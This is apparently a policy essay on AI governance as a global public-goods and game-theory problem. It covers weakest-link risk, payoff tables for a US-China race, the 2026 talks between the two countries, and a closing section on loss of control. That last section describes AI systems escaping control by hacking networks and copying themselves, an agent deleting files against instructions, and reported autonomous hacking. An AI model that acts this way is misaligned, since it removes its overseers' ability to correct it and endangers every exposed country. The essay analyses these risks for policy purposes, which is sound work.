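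In a weakest-link problem, if everyone expects little effort from the others, no one gains by doing more. Varian finds that the parties do better if one moves first in view of the others, because the others then have reason to match its effort, up to the level that suits the least committed of them. Moving first has no such benefit in an aggregate-effort problem, because the first party may contribute nothing, knowing that the second will then have to do the work.

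Each type of problem calls for a different remedy:

- **Aggregate effort:** Enough of the large contributors have to take part, and staying out has to cost something.
- **Weakest link:** The party doing least has to do more, which may require money and training if it lacks the means, or pressure if it lacks the will.
- **Best shot:** Whoever is most likely to succeed needs enough funding, and others need access to the result.

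Barrett's main example of success with aggregate effort is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Anomaly recounts that once enough countries had signed, the treaty imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, which left more than 150 others free to benefit without cutting emissions. Anomaly thinks the design of the treaties explains less of the difference than this comparison suggests, because the ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive. Cost would also matter for AI treaties, since one requiring an inexpensive test would be much easier to enforce than one requiring developers to stop training larger models.

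Polio is a weakest-link problem because the disease can return from any country that has not eliminated it. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem. One rich country might build a deflection system for its own protection, but Anomaly warns that countries able to pay for such goods will still try to leave the cost to one another. Barrett also has separate chapters on mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, and on common standards. Some AI proposals, such as a ban on self-replicating systems, call for mutual restraint.

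For legal liability in weakest-link problems, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a party pays for a failure only if its care fell below a set standard. If a court instead made one party compensate the other for every failure, the party receiving compensation would have no reason to be careful. That does little damage where one party can do all the work, but a weakest-link problem requires care from everyone. With a set standard, each party also knows how much care to expect from the others. A minimum safety standard could give AI developers the same knowledge about each other.

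Blomquist and colleagues apply all three types to AI. They treat standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort that needs broad participation. For weakest links, they recommend basic safety skills and monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI, much as disease control depends on surveillance everywhere. Their examples of best shots are advances in formal verification and robustness. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has certain properties, and robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unusual conditions or attack.

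The standards example doesn't fit Hirshleifer's definition very well, because ten drafts of a standard don't add up to a better standard. Writing a standard is closer to a best-shot problem, while applying it may be a weakest-link problem if one developer could cause a catastrophe by ignoring it. Formal verification has the same two stages. A method discovered by one laboratory could protect everyone, but only if the developers of dangerous systems use it.

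Rivalry hinders the discovery stage less when the discovery gives little commercial or military advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such work to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information even though they compete for customers.

To decide which type a risk belongs to, one can ask what would happen if only the best performer improved, and then what would happen if only the worst did. Misjudging the type wastes money. Giving ten countries equal grants to work on a hard mathematical problem might leave none of them able to solve it, and giving the most careful laboratory another safety team would do nothing about a reckless laboratory elsewhere.

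### A worked example with five developers

Suppose five developers are building frontier models, and each independently risks causing a global catastrophe over some fixed period. One is careless and has a 10% risk, while the other four are careful and have a 1% risk each. These numbers are illustrative.

The world avoids catastrophe only if all five developers avoid causing one. The chance of that is 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.865, which leaves a total risk of about 13.5%. Adding the five risks would give 14%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two developers fail.

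| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 13.5% |
| Halve the careless developer's risk, from 10% to 5% | 8.7% |
| Remove one careful developer's risk entirely | 12.7% |
| Remove all four careful developers' risks entirely | 10.0% |
| Cut the careless developer's risk by one point, from 10% to 9% | 12.6% |

Halving the risk from the careless developer reduces the total risk more than eliminating the risk from the other four. But a cut of one percentage point at any of the five reduces the total by about the same amount. The careless developer deserves most of the attention because it has more risk to remove and probably has not yet taken the easiest precautions.

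The example is therefore not a pure weakest-link problem, in which improvements by the careful developers would achieve nothing. Cornes (2007) treats weakest-link problems as the extreme case of "weaker-link" problems, in which the lowest contributions matter most but the others still count. The total risk also depends on the number of developers. Twenty careful developers with a 1% risk each would produce a total risk of about 18%, more than the original five.

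All of this assumes that the developers fail independently, meaning that one developer's failure does not make another's more or less likely. Suppose instead that all five use the same training method, and that the careful developers can fail only through a flaw in that method that would also make the careless one fail. The careful developers' 1% then lies entirely within the careless developer's 10%, so the total risk is 10%. Removing the risk from one careful developer, or from all four, would not change that total. Fixing the shared flaw would lower it to 9%, and halving the careless developer's risk would lower it to 5%.

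The shared flaw also makes simultaneous failures far more likely. The chance that all five developers fail is one in a billion with independent risks, but one in a hundred with the shared flaw. That would matter a great deal to anyone counting on one developer's AI to help contain another's.

Models from different developers may not be independent in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, and may therefore have the same vulnerabilities. Testing several developers' models against the same attacks can show how much their weaknesses overlap, at least for the attacks the testers think of.

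Competition can also link the risks, since careful and careless developers want the same customers. Suppose one careful developer left the field, and the careless developer's risk rose from 10% to 12% as it hurried to take the customers left behind. The total risk would then be about 14.6%, so the careful developer's departure would have made the world less safe. Careful developers could also lower the careless developer's risk by publishing safety methods that it adopted. An estimate of a policy's effect should therefore include how the other developers would respond.

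### Would activity moving abroad undercut national rules?

Companies sometimes avoid strict rules by moving to places with weaker ones, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. In *AI regulation*, Filippo Lancieri examines how countries and companies behave strategically as they compete over how to regulate AI. The paper's simplest model has three steps. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then adapt their products or try to evade the rules. Finally, the government either accepts some evasion or extends its rules across borders.

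The damage from evading a rule depends on the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. If a company withdraws a biased lending program from a country and sells it elsewhere, the country loses some business but gets the protection it wanted. If a company moves a dangerous training run abroad, the country loses the business and is still exposed to the risk.

The best evidence is what companies did after a rule took effect, including where they trained models, hired staff and rented computing power. Comparing them with similar companies that the rule did not cover helps separate its effect from other reasons to move, such as cheap electricity or lower taxes. A threat to leave is poor evidence because a company can easily make one without acting on it, and the threat might persuade a government to drop the rule. A company's risky work may not stay in the country where its customers are. If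 the law there covers only sales, the company can train its models abroad and keep selling at home.

Companies that rent out computing power are a natural place to look for moves to places with less oversight. *AI Governance Day*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), says these companies could help governments by keeping records, checking on customers' activities and acting against those that break the rules. The ITU adds that international cooperation makes the companies and their customers less likely to move to avoid oversight.

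Cooperation still needs someone to enforce it. The United Nations University notes that bodies such as the UN and the G20 have influence through legitimacy and coordination, not enforcement. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that governance below the national level, such as by companies and professional groups, reduces some risks but is insufficient when individuals stand to gain enough from harmful conduct.

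Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a system that would rely on trade restrictions, as the Montreal Protocol did. Jurisdictions would earn certification by meeting minimum standards for advanced AI. Certified countries could restrict imports from uncertified ones and refuse to export specialized hardware and other inputs to them. Adopting these controls could be a condition of certification. Such a system might work well against a small country that tried to attract developers with weak rules, but it would work less well against a large power that made its own chips and had a big domestic market.

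### Which policies are worth internationalizing

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from policies instead of risks. They note that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every AI issue needs it. They identify four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- **Cross-border externalities:** One country's AI activity has effects on people in others.
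- **Regulatory arbitrage:** Companies can move to avoid stricter rules.
- **Uneven governance capacity:** Some governments are much less able than others to regulate AI.
- **Interoperability:** National rules and technical standards need to work together.

They then used these factors to assess nine policy areas involving data, computing power and models. The table briefly explains each area.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of internationalizing |
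|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Rules for companies that rent out computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Records of where a text, image or recording came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collection of reports on failures and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and reducing risks | Strong |
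| Data privacy | Protection of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Control over who can obtain AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reduction of unfair treatment by AI systems | Lower or mixed |

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the study it collaborated on, recommends that governments handle the last four areas nationally or with less international coordination.

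These results help in choosing policies, but a "strong" rating does not prove that the underlying risk is shared. Three of the factors match parts of the five-question test: externalities concern exposure, arbitrage concerns activity moving abroad, and uneven capacity can create weak links. Interoperability is different because countries can gain from common standards even if every harm stays local. For example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that developers may be unwilling to export powerful AI to countries with inconsistent rules. Common rules would then help AI spread even if they did not make it safer. Interoperability probably explains part of content provenance's high rating, since a label identifying an AI-made video is of little use abroad if foreign software cannot read it.

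An area with a "lower or mixed" rating can still be relevant to shared risks. Chips are necessary for training frontier models, and the certification plan by Trager and colleagues depends on joint controls over hardware exports. Robert Trager also co-wrote the study that gave chip distribution the lower rating. The two positions are compatible if cooperation on chips has large benefits for some purposes and serious drawbacks or small benefits for others.

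*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives similar grounds for international rules, namely that AI's effects and development both cross borders. Bengio and colleagues adopt the four factors more directly, listing them as problems that are harder to solve without international coordination. This is weak independent support, because Stephen Clare and Malcolm Murray worked on both publications.

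Bengio and colleagues also note that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules, and can involve long negotiations among governments with different values. A government that handles a local problem internationally accepts these drawbacks for little extra protection. Even for a shared risk, the negotiations need not begin with every country. If the harm can start in only two or three countries, an agreement among them could protect the rest, provided that they can trust one another to keep it.

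## How to tell a shared risk from a contest between two rivals

The few countries that could cause an AI catastrophe are also competing with one another, so a single project can give one of them an advantage while endangering every country. In a pure contest, one side gains whatever the other loses, so the two have nothing to agree on, whereas in a global commons problem the same event hurts both. AI development by the United States and China has elements of each, and a small table of payoffs shows which one prevails under which assumptions.

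### A payoff table for two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their most dangerous AI projects or to race. A state that races alone gains g in military and economic power, and the state it leaves behind loses l. Each state that races also adds a probability q of a catastrophe that would harm each state by L. If both race, neither gets ahead, and the chance of catastrophe is about 2q.

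| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −l − qL; B: g − qL |
| **A races** | A: g − qL; B: −l − qL | A: −2qL; B: −2qL |

The next table shows A's payoffs for four sets of made-up numbers, and B's payoffs mirror them. L is always 100, so each percentage point of q adds 1 to each state's expected loss.

| Outcome | g = 4, l = 4, q = 1% | g = 4, l = 4, q = 6% | g = 2, l = 6, q = 4% | g = 6, l = 2, q = 4% |
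|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races alone | 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| A restrains while B races | −5 | −10 | −10 | −6 |
| Both race | −2 | −12 | −8 | −8 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint is best for both | Assurance game | Chicken |

When q is 1%, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing earns A 3 instead of 0 if B restrains, and −2 instead of −5 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both restrained. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

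Raising q to 6% removes the dilemma. A now loses 2 if it races alone, and if B races, A gets −12 by racing too and −10 by restraining. Each state would restrain even if it expected the other to race, so neither needs a treaty.

The third set of numbers produces an assurance game, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. A holds back if B does, because 0 is better than −2, but races if B races, because −8 is better than −10. The fourth set produces a game of chicken, in which each state wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, so each tries to convince the other that it will never give way.

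All four results follow from comparing qL, the risk a racer brings on itself, with g and l. A state wants to race against a restrained rival if g is greater than qL, and against a racing rival if l is greater than qL.

In the assurance game, A's decision depends on how much it trusts B. With the numbers above, A should restrain if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. That threshold would be 75% if q were 3%, and 25% if q were 5%. A therefore needs less trust in B to cooperate when the danger is greater.

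Nobody has measured q, so governments act on what they believe about it. Suppose g and l are both 4, A believes that q is 1%, and B believes that it is 6%. A will race and B will hold back. If B is right, A ends up at −2 and B at −10, so the cautious state loses more from the other's mistake. Evidence about q that both governments accept could help more than a promise, because it could turn the first game into the second.

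### Ten exposed countries instead of two

Now suppose that ten countries would suffer from the catastrophe, although only A and B are able to race. At q = 1%, a state that races alone gains 4, takes on an expected loss of 1 itself, and imposes a total expected loss of 9 on the other nine. Racing benefits that state on balance as long as q is below 4%. But once q is above 0.4%, the ten countries' combined expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the racer's gain, even without counting what its rival loses by falling behind. When q is between 0.4% and 4%, a government that considers only its own interests will therefore race, even though the ten countries together would be better off if it did not.

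A catastrophe that strikes every country in full differs from the overgrazed pasture because the harm isn't divided. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper on coordination failures, restates the economist Thomas Schelling's point that when a fixed amount of harm is divided among everyone, each person's share shrinks as the group grows, and the temptation to cause the harm increases. In a catastrophe that isn't divided, the racer's own expected loss is 1 whether two countries are exposed or two hundred. Exposing more countries adds to the harm that the racer ignores, but it doesn't make racing more tempting.

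The example also shows that good relations between Washington and Beijing are not enough to protect everyone else. If both race at q = 1%, they bear a combined expected loss of 4 and the eight bystanders bear 16. An agreement to restrain would avoid both losses, so the bystanders could help pay for it and still come out ahead. But if racing also brought each racer 3 in economic growth that the others did not share, A and B would each come out 1 ahead when both raced, and they would have no reason to stop. Their interests would be in harmony, while the other eight countries would still face an expected loss of 16.

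### Relative gains

The analysis so far assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Governments also worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. A deal that benefits both states may alarm the one that benefits less, because the other could spend the difference on weapons.

This concern can make racing attractive again despite the danger. With g and l at 4 and q at 6%, racing alone gives A a payoff of −2 and B a payoff of −10. Suppose A subtracts half of B's payoff from its own. B's loss of 10 then counts as a gain of 5 for A, so racing alone is worth 3 to A, while mutual restraint is still worth 0. Mutual racing is worth −6, and restraining while B races is worth −9. If B weighs A's payoff the same way, the two are back in a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, that happens whenever both put a weight above one-fifth on the rival's payoff.

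The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts B's losses in a shared catastrophe as a gain for A. If A gave B's payoff the same weight as its own, it would be indifferent to a disaster that destroyed both countries equally, and few governments feel that way. If A compares only the two states' power and leaves out the catastrophe, the weight on B's payoff has to exceed one-half before racing is A's better choice.

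The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in a 1991 article, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, that concerns about relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. For example, suppose states A and B cooperate on a project and each gains 3. If they are the only two states, A gains nothing relative to its rival. If there are ten states, the other nine gain an average of one-third, so A gains about 2.7 relative to the average competitor. Even a state that cares only about its rank would then want to take part, and would fear staying out while others cooperated.

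Snidal's argument is less reassuring about AI than it seems, for two reasons. First, it assumes that a state compares itself with many others. If American officials compare the United States mainly with China, the presence of 190 other countries changes little. Second, a state that cares only about rank has no reason to contribute to a public good such as global protection, though it has little reason to fear that protection either. If the project's benefit of 3 reached all ten countries, A would gain no advantage over the others, and if A had contributed 1 toward it, A would have fallen behind by 1.

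Relative gains also affect what kind of agreement a rival would accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently in second place. The payoff table supports this. At q = 1%, suppose that mutual restraint would freeze B behind A and lower B's payoff by 3, while a race would let B catch up. B would get −3 from restraint and −2 from the race, so it would choose the race. Salib therefore thinks the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both sides. A credible threat would lower B's payoff from racing, but it could also convince B that A was trying to keep it behind.

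### Nuclear crises, where two powers hold the remedy

War between two nuclear powers would hurt countries that had no part in it, through fallout, lost trade and perhaps failed harvests. But preventing such a war is a different problem from preventing the escape of an AI system. Specialists use the term "crisis stability" for a confrontation in which neither side has a reason to strike first.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways an AI race could weaken that stability. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide, and governments might hand some decisions about launching nuclear weapons to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and weaker nuclear states that are losing ground might find automation attractive. AI is also harder to count than planes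 or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

AI might also help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. The other side would then lose its ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even efforts assisted by superintelligent AI. But they point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

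Bystander countries can do little about these risks. Brazil can't put a human in charge of American or Chinese launch decisions, so neither power can leave that job to Brazil. Free riding, which is central to a global commons problem, therefore hardly arises, even though the harm is widely shared. An agreement between the United States and China could provide most of the available protection against a war between them, but India and Pakistan would need their own agreement.

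| | Contest for advantage | Nuclear crisis between two powers | Global commons problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | The side that falls behind | Both powers and many bystanders | Every country |
| Would the danger remain if the rival dropped out? | No | No | Yes |
| Who can provide the remedy? | Each side, at the other's expense | The two powers | Anyone whose effort lowers the risk |
| Main obstacle to agreement | Opposed interests | Mistrust and misjudgment | Free riding |

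The second row is often the easiest to apply. If China stopped all work on frontier AI tomorrow, an American developer could still lose control of its own system, but American fear of an AI-guided Chinese first strike would fade.

Another test is whether one side's protection makes the other less safe. A system that tracks enemy submarines protects its owner by threatening the other side's deterrent. A reliable way to shut down an escaped AI system protects both sides, whichever one invented it.

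The same event can be both a shared risk and part of a contest between rivals. An escaped AI system that attacked computer networks would be a shared danger, and a government that mistook it for a rival's attack might respond with force. Racing to develop AI can also connect the two problems, since haste could make accidents more likely and rivals more suspicious of each other.

### The case that rivalry dominates

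*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argues in detail for putting the contest first. It sets out one scenario for 2028 in which the United States and its allies have a commanding lead in AI, and another in which China has nearly caught up or gone ahead.

The argument begins with what the winner could do. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. AI could also shift the military balance quickly, since a government could start using a new autonomous targeting ability within weeks. In the payoff table, this means that g and l are very large. If falling behind meant being dominated by another state, l might approach L, and a risk of a few percentage points would deter no one.

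Another part of the argument concerns safety, and advocates of cooperation will find it harder to dismiss. When two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A country with a long lead can slow down, because a pause of a few months would not leave it behind. Anthropic thinks that stricter export controls on chips, and action against copying American models through their outputs, could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects safety talks with Chinese experts to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

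The paper adds that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A US government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. If q is higher for a Chinese racer than for an American one, keeping China behind might protect everyone, including people in China.

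These figures are good evidence that safeguards against misuse were weaker, at least in the models the center tested. They are worse evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses malicious requests may still act against its developer's wishes.

The safety argument also depends on how China responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American racing adds a risk of 1% and Chinese racing adds 5%. If China stopped racing in response to a large American lead, the total would fall from about 6% to 1%. If China instead sped up and its risk rose to 7%, the total would be about 8%. Rendall and colleagues fear the second outcome. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to do so.

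The ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy writing to religious dogma and accuses it of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its competitors. Neither point shows that Anthropic's argument is wrong. The argument most needs support for its claim that a leading country would use its lead to slow down, since a government that believed AI would decide the balance of power might prefer to extend the lead.

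### The case that coordination fails for structural reasons

A different argument accepts that both countries would be better off with restraint and predicts that they will race anyway. Dasdan lists five conditions that together make what the paper calls a structural tragedy:

- Several independent parties make their own decisions.
- Each has two choices, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful choice pays better whatever the others do.
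- Everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected.
- Enforcing an agreement is difficult.

The paper shows, with computer-checked proofs, that the third and fourth conditions guarantee a single equilibrium that is worse for everyone than cooperation. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. When the parties are identical, this result holds only if both conditions are met. The other conditions describe the setting and help explain why the parties can't easily escape that outcome.

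Dasdan then scores real cases by how strongly they meet the conditions. Governing AI breakthroughs scores worst, followed by climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. In a separate comparison, AI looks less favorable than past arms control successes on most of eight dimensions. Dasdan also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones while diplomats discussed limits on such weapons.

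The proofs show what follows from the conditions, but not whether AI meets them. With g and l at 4, the third condition holds when q is 1% and fails when q is 6%. Dasdan makes the argument about AI conditional on these payoffs and calls the index heuristic. The drone war is a limited parallel because a drone mostly harms the enemy, while an AI catastrophe would harm the country that caused it.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, gives a reason to think that cooperation on AI won't get easier with time. It argues that overfishing and climate change start as prisoner's dilemmas and turn into assurance games as the damage mounts, because no country gains once the fish are gone, and countries that meet every year can punish those that cheat. According to the post, AI differs because it doesn't deplete a shared resource, a rival's progress is hard to see, and the first country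 to build a superintelligent system might end the contest before others could punish it.

Repeated rounds can remove the incentive to cheat in the prisoner's dilemma with q at 1%. If the two states face the same choice every year, and each has promised to race forever if it catches the other racing, a state that cheats gains 3 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Cheating brings no net gain if the state values each year at 60% or more of the year before. If cheating stayed hidden for one extra year, that threshold would rise to about 77%. If a government expected the race to be over within a year, a threat about later years would not deter it. These calculations leave out the chance that a catastrophe ends the game, and researchers have built more elaborate models of AI races.

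Real governments also have more than two choices. They can slow some kinds of work and continue others, or agree on a limit that rises over time. An agreement on one dangerous activity can succeed where an agreement to stop racing altogether would fail, because governments are less tempted to break it.

### The case for mutual restraint

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) take the opposite view from Dasdan. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint in frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state.

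In the payoff table, that view requires qL to be greater than both g and l. Restraint is then rational even for a state that completely distrusts its rival. The prize for racing may also be smaller than it looks. A state gets it only if it can control the system it builds, and haste makes control less likely, as the blog post that calls AI a lasting prisoner's dilemma acknowledges. If a state that races alone has a good chance of losing control, g shrinks and q grows. A winner might also lose its lead quickly, because others could steal the model or build their own. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one side can win a race, and it may not be the side that started it.

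If qL is greater than g but less than l, restraint is rational only for a state that expects its rival to restrain itself too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks the two countries can manage without trust if they agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each government needs enough confidence that the other is constrained, which inspection can provide when goodwill can't. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

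Verification matters a great deal here. The blog post notes that nuclear tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces, whereas AI development takes place inside data centers. It suggests monitoring computing power, one of the few inputs that outsiders can observe. In the repeated game, quicker detection made restraint possible for less patient governments. In the assurance game, inspections could raise A's confidence in B above the 50% that A needed. Inspections alone would not be enough in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because A would prefer to race even if it were certain that B would not. An agreement there also needs penalties that make cheating worse than complying.

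Of the three arguments, the case for restraint depends most on what people believe, so new evidence could change its strength the most. Both governments would find it more persuasive after a convincing demonstration that developers could not control advanced systems, and less persuasive after a long period of safe progress, even if the danger had not fallen.

### Privileged groups and diluted responsibility

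If countries can't reach an agreement, one of them may still act alone. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a public good to pay for all of it. The large country that spent 4 on a safety measure worth 5.5 to itself was in a privileged group. Olson also described intermediate groups, in which no member gains enough to pay alone but each can notice whether the others contribute. In the largest groups, which he called latent, members don't notice whether any one of them contributes.

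By this reasoning, it helps that there are few AI powers. When g and l are 4 and q is 6%, each racer gives up 4 by restraining itself but avoids an expected loss of 6, so it restrains itself without being asked, and other countries benefit without contributing. When q is 1%, a racer still gives up 4 but avoids an expected loss of only 1. The two racers are then at best an intermediate group, in which each can watch the other, if monitoring works, and decide whether to restrain itself based on what it sees.

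Companies are less likely than states to pay for protection on their own, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage worldwide, and the company responsible is worth 2 units. A 1% risk of that catastrophe is an expected loss of 10 units to the world, but at most 0.02 units to the company's owners as shareholders. Liability law can't close this gap, because a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims. The owners and staff would also suffer personally, which gives them a reason to prevent the catastrophe besides the company's financial losses.

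Some worry that treating AI risk as a commons problem makes it easier for the leading states and companies to avoid responsibility. If the risk belongs to everyone, a government can put off acting until everyone else does, and a company can describe the consequences of its own decisions as a challenge for humanity. Hardin's parable encourages this because its herdsmen are all equally to blame.

A country can be exposed to a risk without being responsible for it. In the ten-country example, all ten are in danger, but A and B create the entire risk. At q = 1%, a country that races alone gains 4 and imposes an expected loss of 9 on the others. Treating that loss as an externality clarifies who owes what to whom, and supports making the racers pay. Treating AI as a contest can also provide an excuse for racing, since each side can say that slowing down would let the other win.

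This answers the worry logically, but a diplomatic problem remains. A declaration signed by dozens of governments is more likely to mention "shared responsibility" than to name two countries and five companies. One way around this is a computing-power threshold, such as those South Korea and China apply, which singles out the largest developers without accusing anyone by name.

### The US-China talks of 2026

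In 2026, the United States and China began to discuss AI while continuing to compete over it. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, the first of three meetings by the end of November. South China Morning Post's *Xi-Trump aftermath, space tactics, AI policy change* (2026) lists some of the analysis that followed the May meeting. Also in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on terrorists' access to advanced models.

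China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi was in Washington that week on a state visit. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he urged AI safeguards at the White House, while Trump resisted new curbs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on September 25 that the leaders had met without reaching a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced before the meeting that they planned to set up an incident line.

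The next day, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in these agreements, but quoted analysts who thought the working-level contacts could make relations more stable.

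An incident channel could help with two of the problems in the table. A prompt warning that an AI system had escaped would give other countries time to protect themselves, and it could stop a rival from mistaking the accident for an attack. But a government that reports an accident also reveals something about its technology and weaknesses. As late as November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without agreed thresholds, each side can decide that its own accident is too minor to report.

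The November round was due to take place around a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said beforehand that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models. Three days before Trump and Xi met on November 19, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad.

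The main result Bessent announced was that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that this had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These statements are compatible because the two powers can reduce the military danger only together, while each wants the technological lead for itself.

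Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. The understanding could still be useful if each military has its own reasons to keep people in charge. In that case their situation is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and a public statement helps each know what to expect from the other.

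The Shenzhen meeting produced less on dangers that would reach every country. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, without specifying them. Bessent's account, as AsiaOne reported it, included no results from the planned exchange on testing and no news of the incident channel. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The eight bystanders in the payoff example depend on limits that the two racers have not yet agreed to.

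Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

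## Loss of control over advanced AI

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. It was the only risk to appear at least in part on all five lists of proposed shared risks. No state could use such a system for its own ends, as it could a weapon it owns, so the effects could fall on the country whose company built the system as easily as on that country's rivals.

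"Loss of control" covers events of very different sizes. If an AI agent deletes its owner's files against instructions, the damage stays inside one company. At the other extreme, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future, even if people survive in comfort. The argument that nations share this risk concerns events large enough to spread beyond the developer and its country.

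### Applying the five questions

The internet is the main route by which loss of control could cross borders. A system able to break into computers could reach machines in any connected country, and one able to copy itself onto them would no longer depend on its developer's servers. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route, in which institutions hand so many decisions to AI that people can no longer realistically take them back. That could begin in one country and spread, because governments that held back might fall behind others.

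A country can partly protect itself on its own by securing its power grid, keeping manual controls working, and storing food and fuel. These defenses would help against a limited failure and against ordinary hackers, but they would do much less against an AI system that found weaknesses faster than people could repair them. Even if the country's own networks kept working, it would suffer if its trading partners' networks failed.

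The harm can start wherever someone trains or runs a sufficiently capable system. Few companies train frontier models, but other organizations test them, and others could steal them. Harm can also start before a model is released. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). That review would come too late if a system escaped while its developer was still testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

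If developers moved their work abroad, as with the relocated training run described earlier, national rules would be much less effective and the government would lose its power to inspect the work.

### The least careful developer and the best method

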